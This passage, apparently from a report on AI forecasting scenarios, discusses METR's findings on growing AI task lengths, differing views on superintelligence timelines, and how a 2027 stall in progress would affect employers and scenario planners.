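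Tadepalli (2026) had largely endorsed METR's findings, and in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* he still thinks they show that AI is speeding up AI research. But he cautions that they don't show that an AI which excels at AI research will go on to master everything else. Developers may lack the data to train it in other fields, and METR's findings aren't evidence against such a ceiling. He also thinks more computing power for experiments probably explains part of the acceleration. If so, a chip shortage could slow progress again.

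Others have drawn the opposite conclusion. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected reactions to METR's findings and reported that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030, though it also found many sceptics.

A later stall would also be a different scenario, because employers would have more capable AI. In the OECD's scenario, employers have AI that loses track of long tasks. If progress stalled in 2027, they would have AI that could work alone on a piece of software for a day or more and solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, though it might never learn to run a department. Even without further progress, this AI would put many more jobs at risk, and companies could spend years finding uses for it.

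Planners would probably notice such a stall quickly, because the length of task that AI can complete should grow about sixfold in a year if it doubles every 4.5 months. But the measure may fail before any stall occurs, because METR needs ever longer tasks to test the best systems.

For now, planners would have to write this scenario themselves. The five strict stalls date from 2019 to 2025, and none of the four sets written in 2026 includes a new one.
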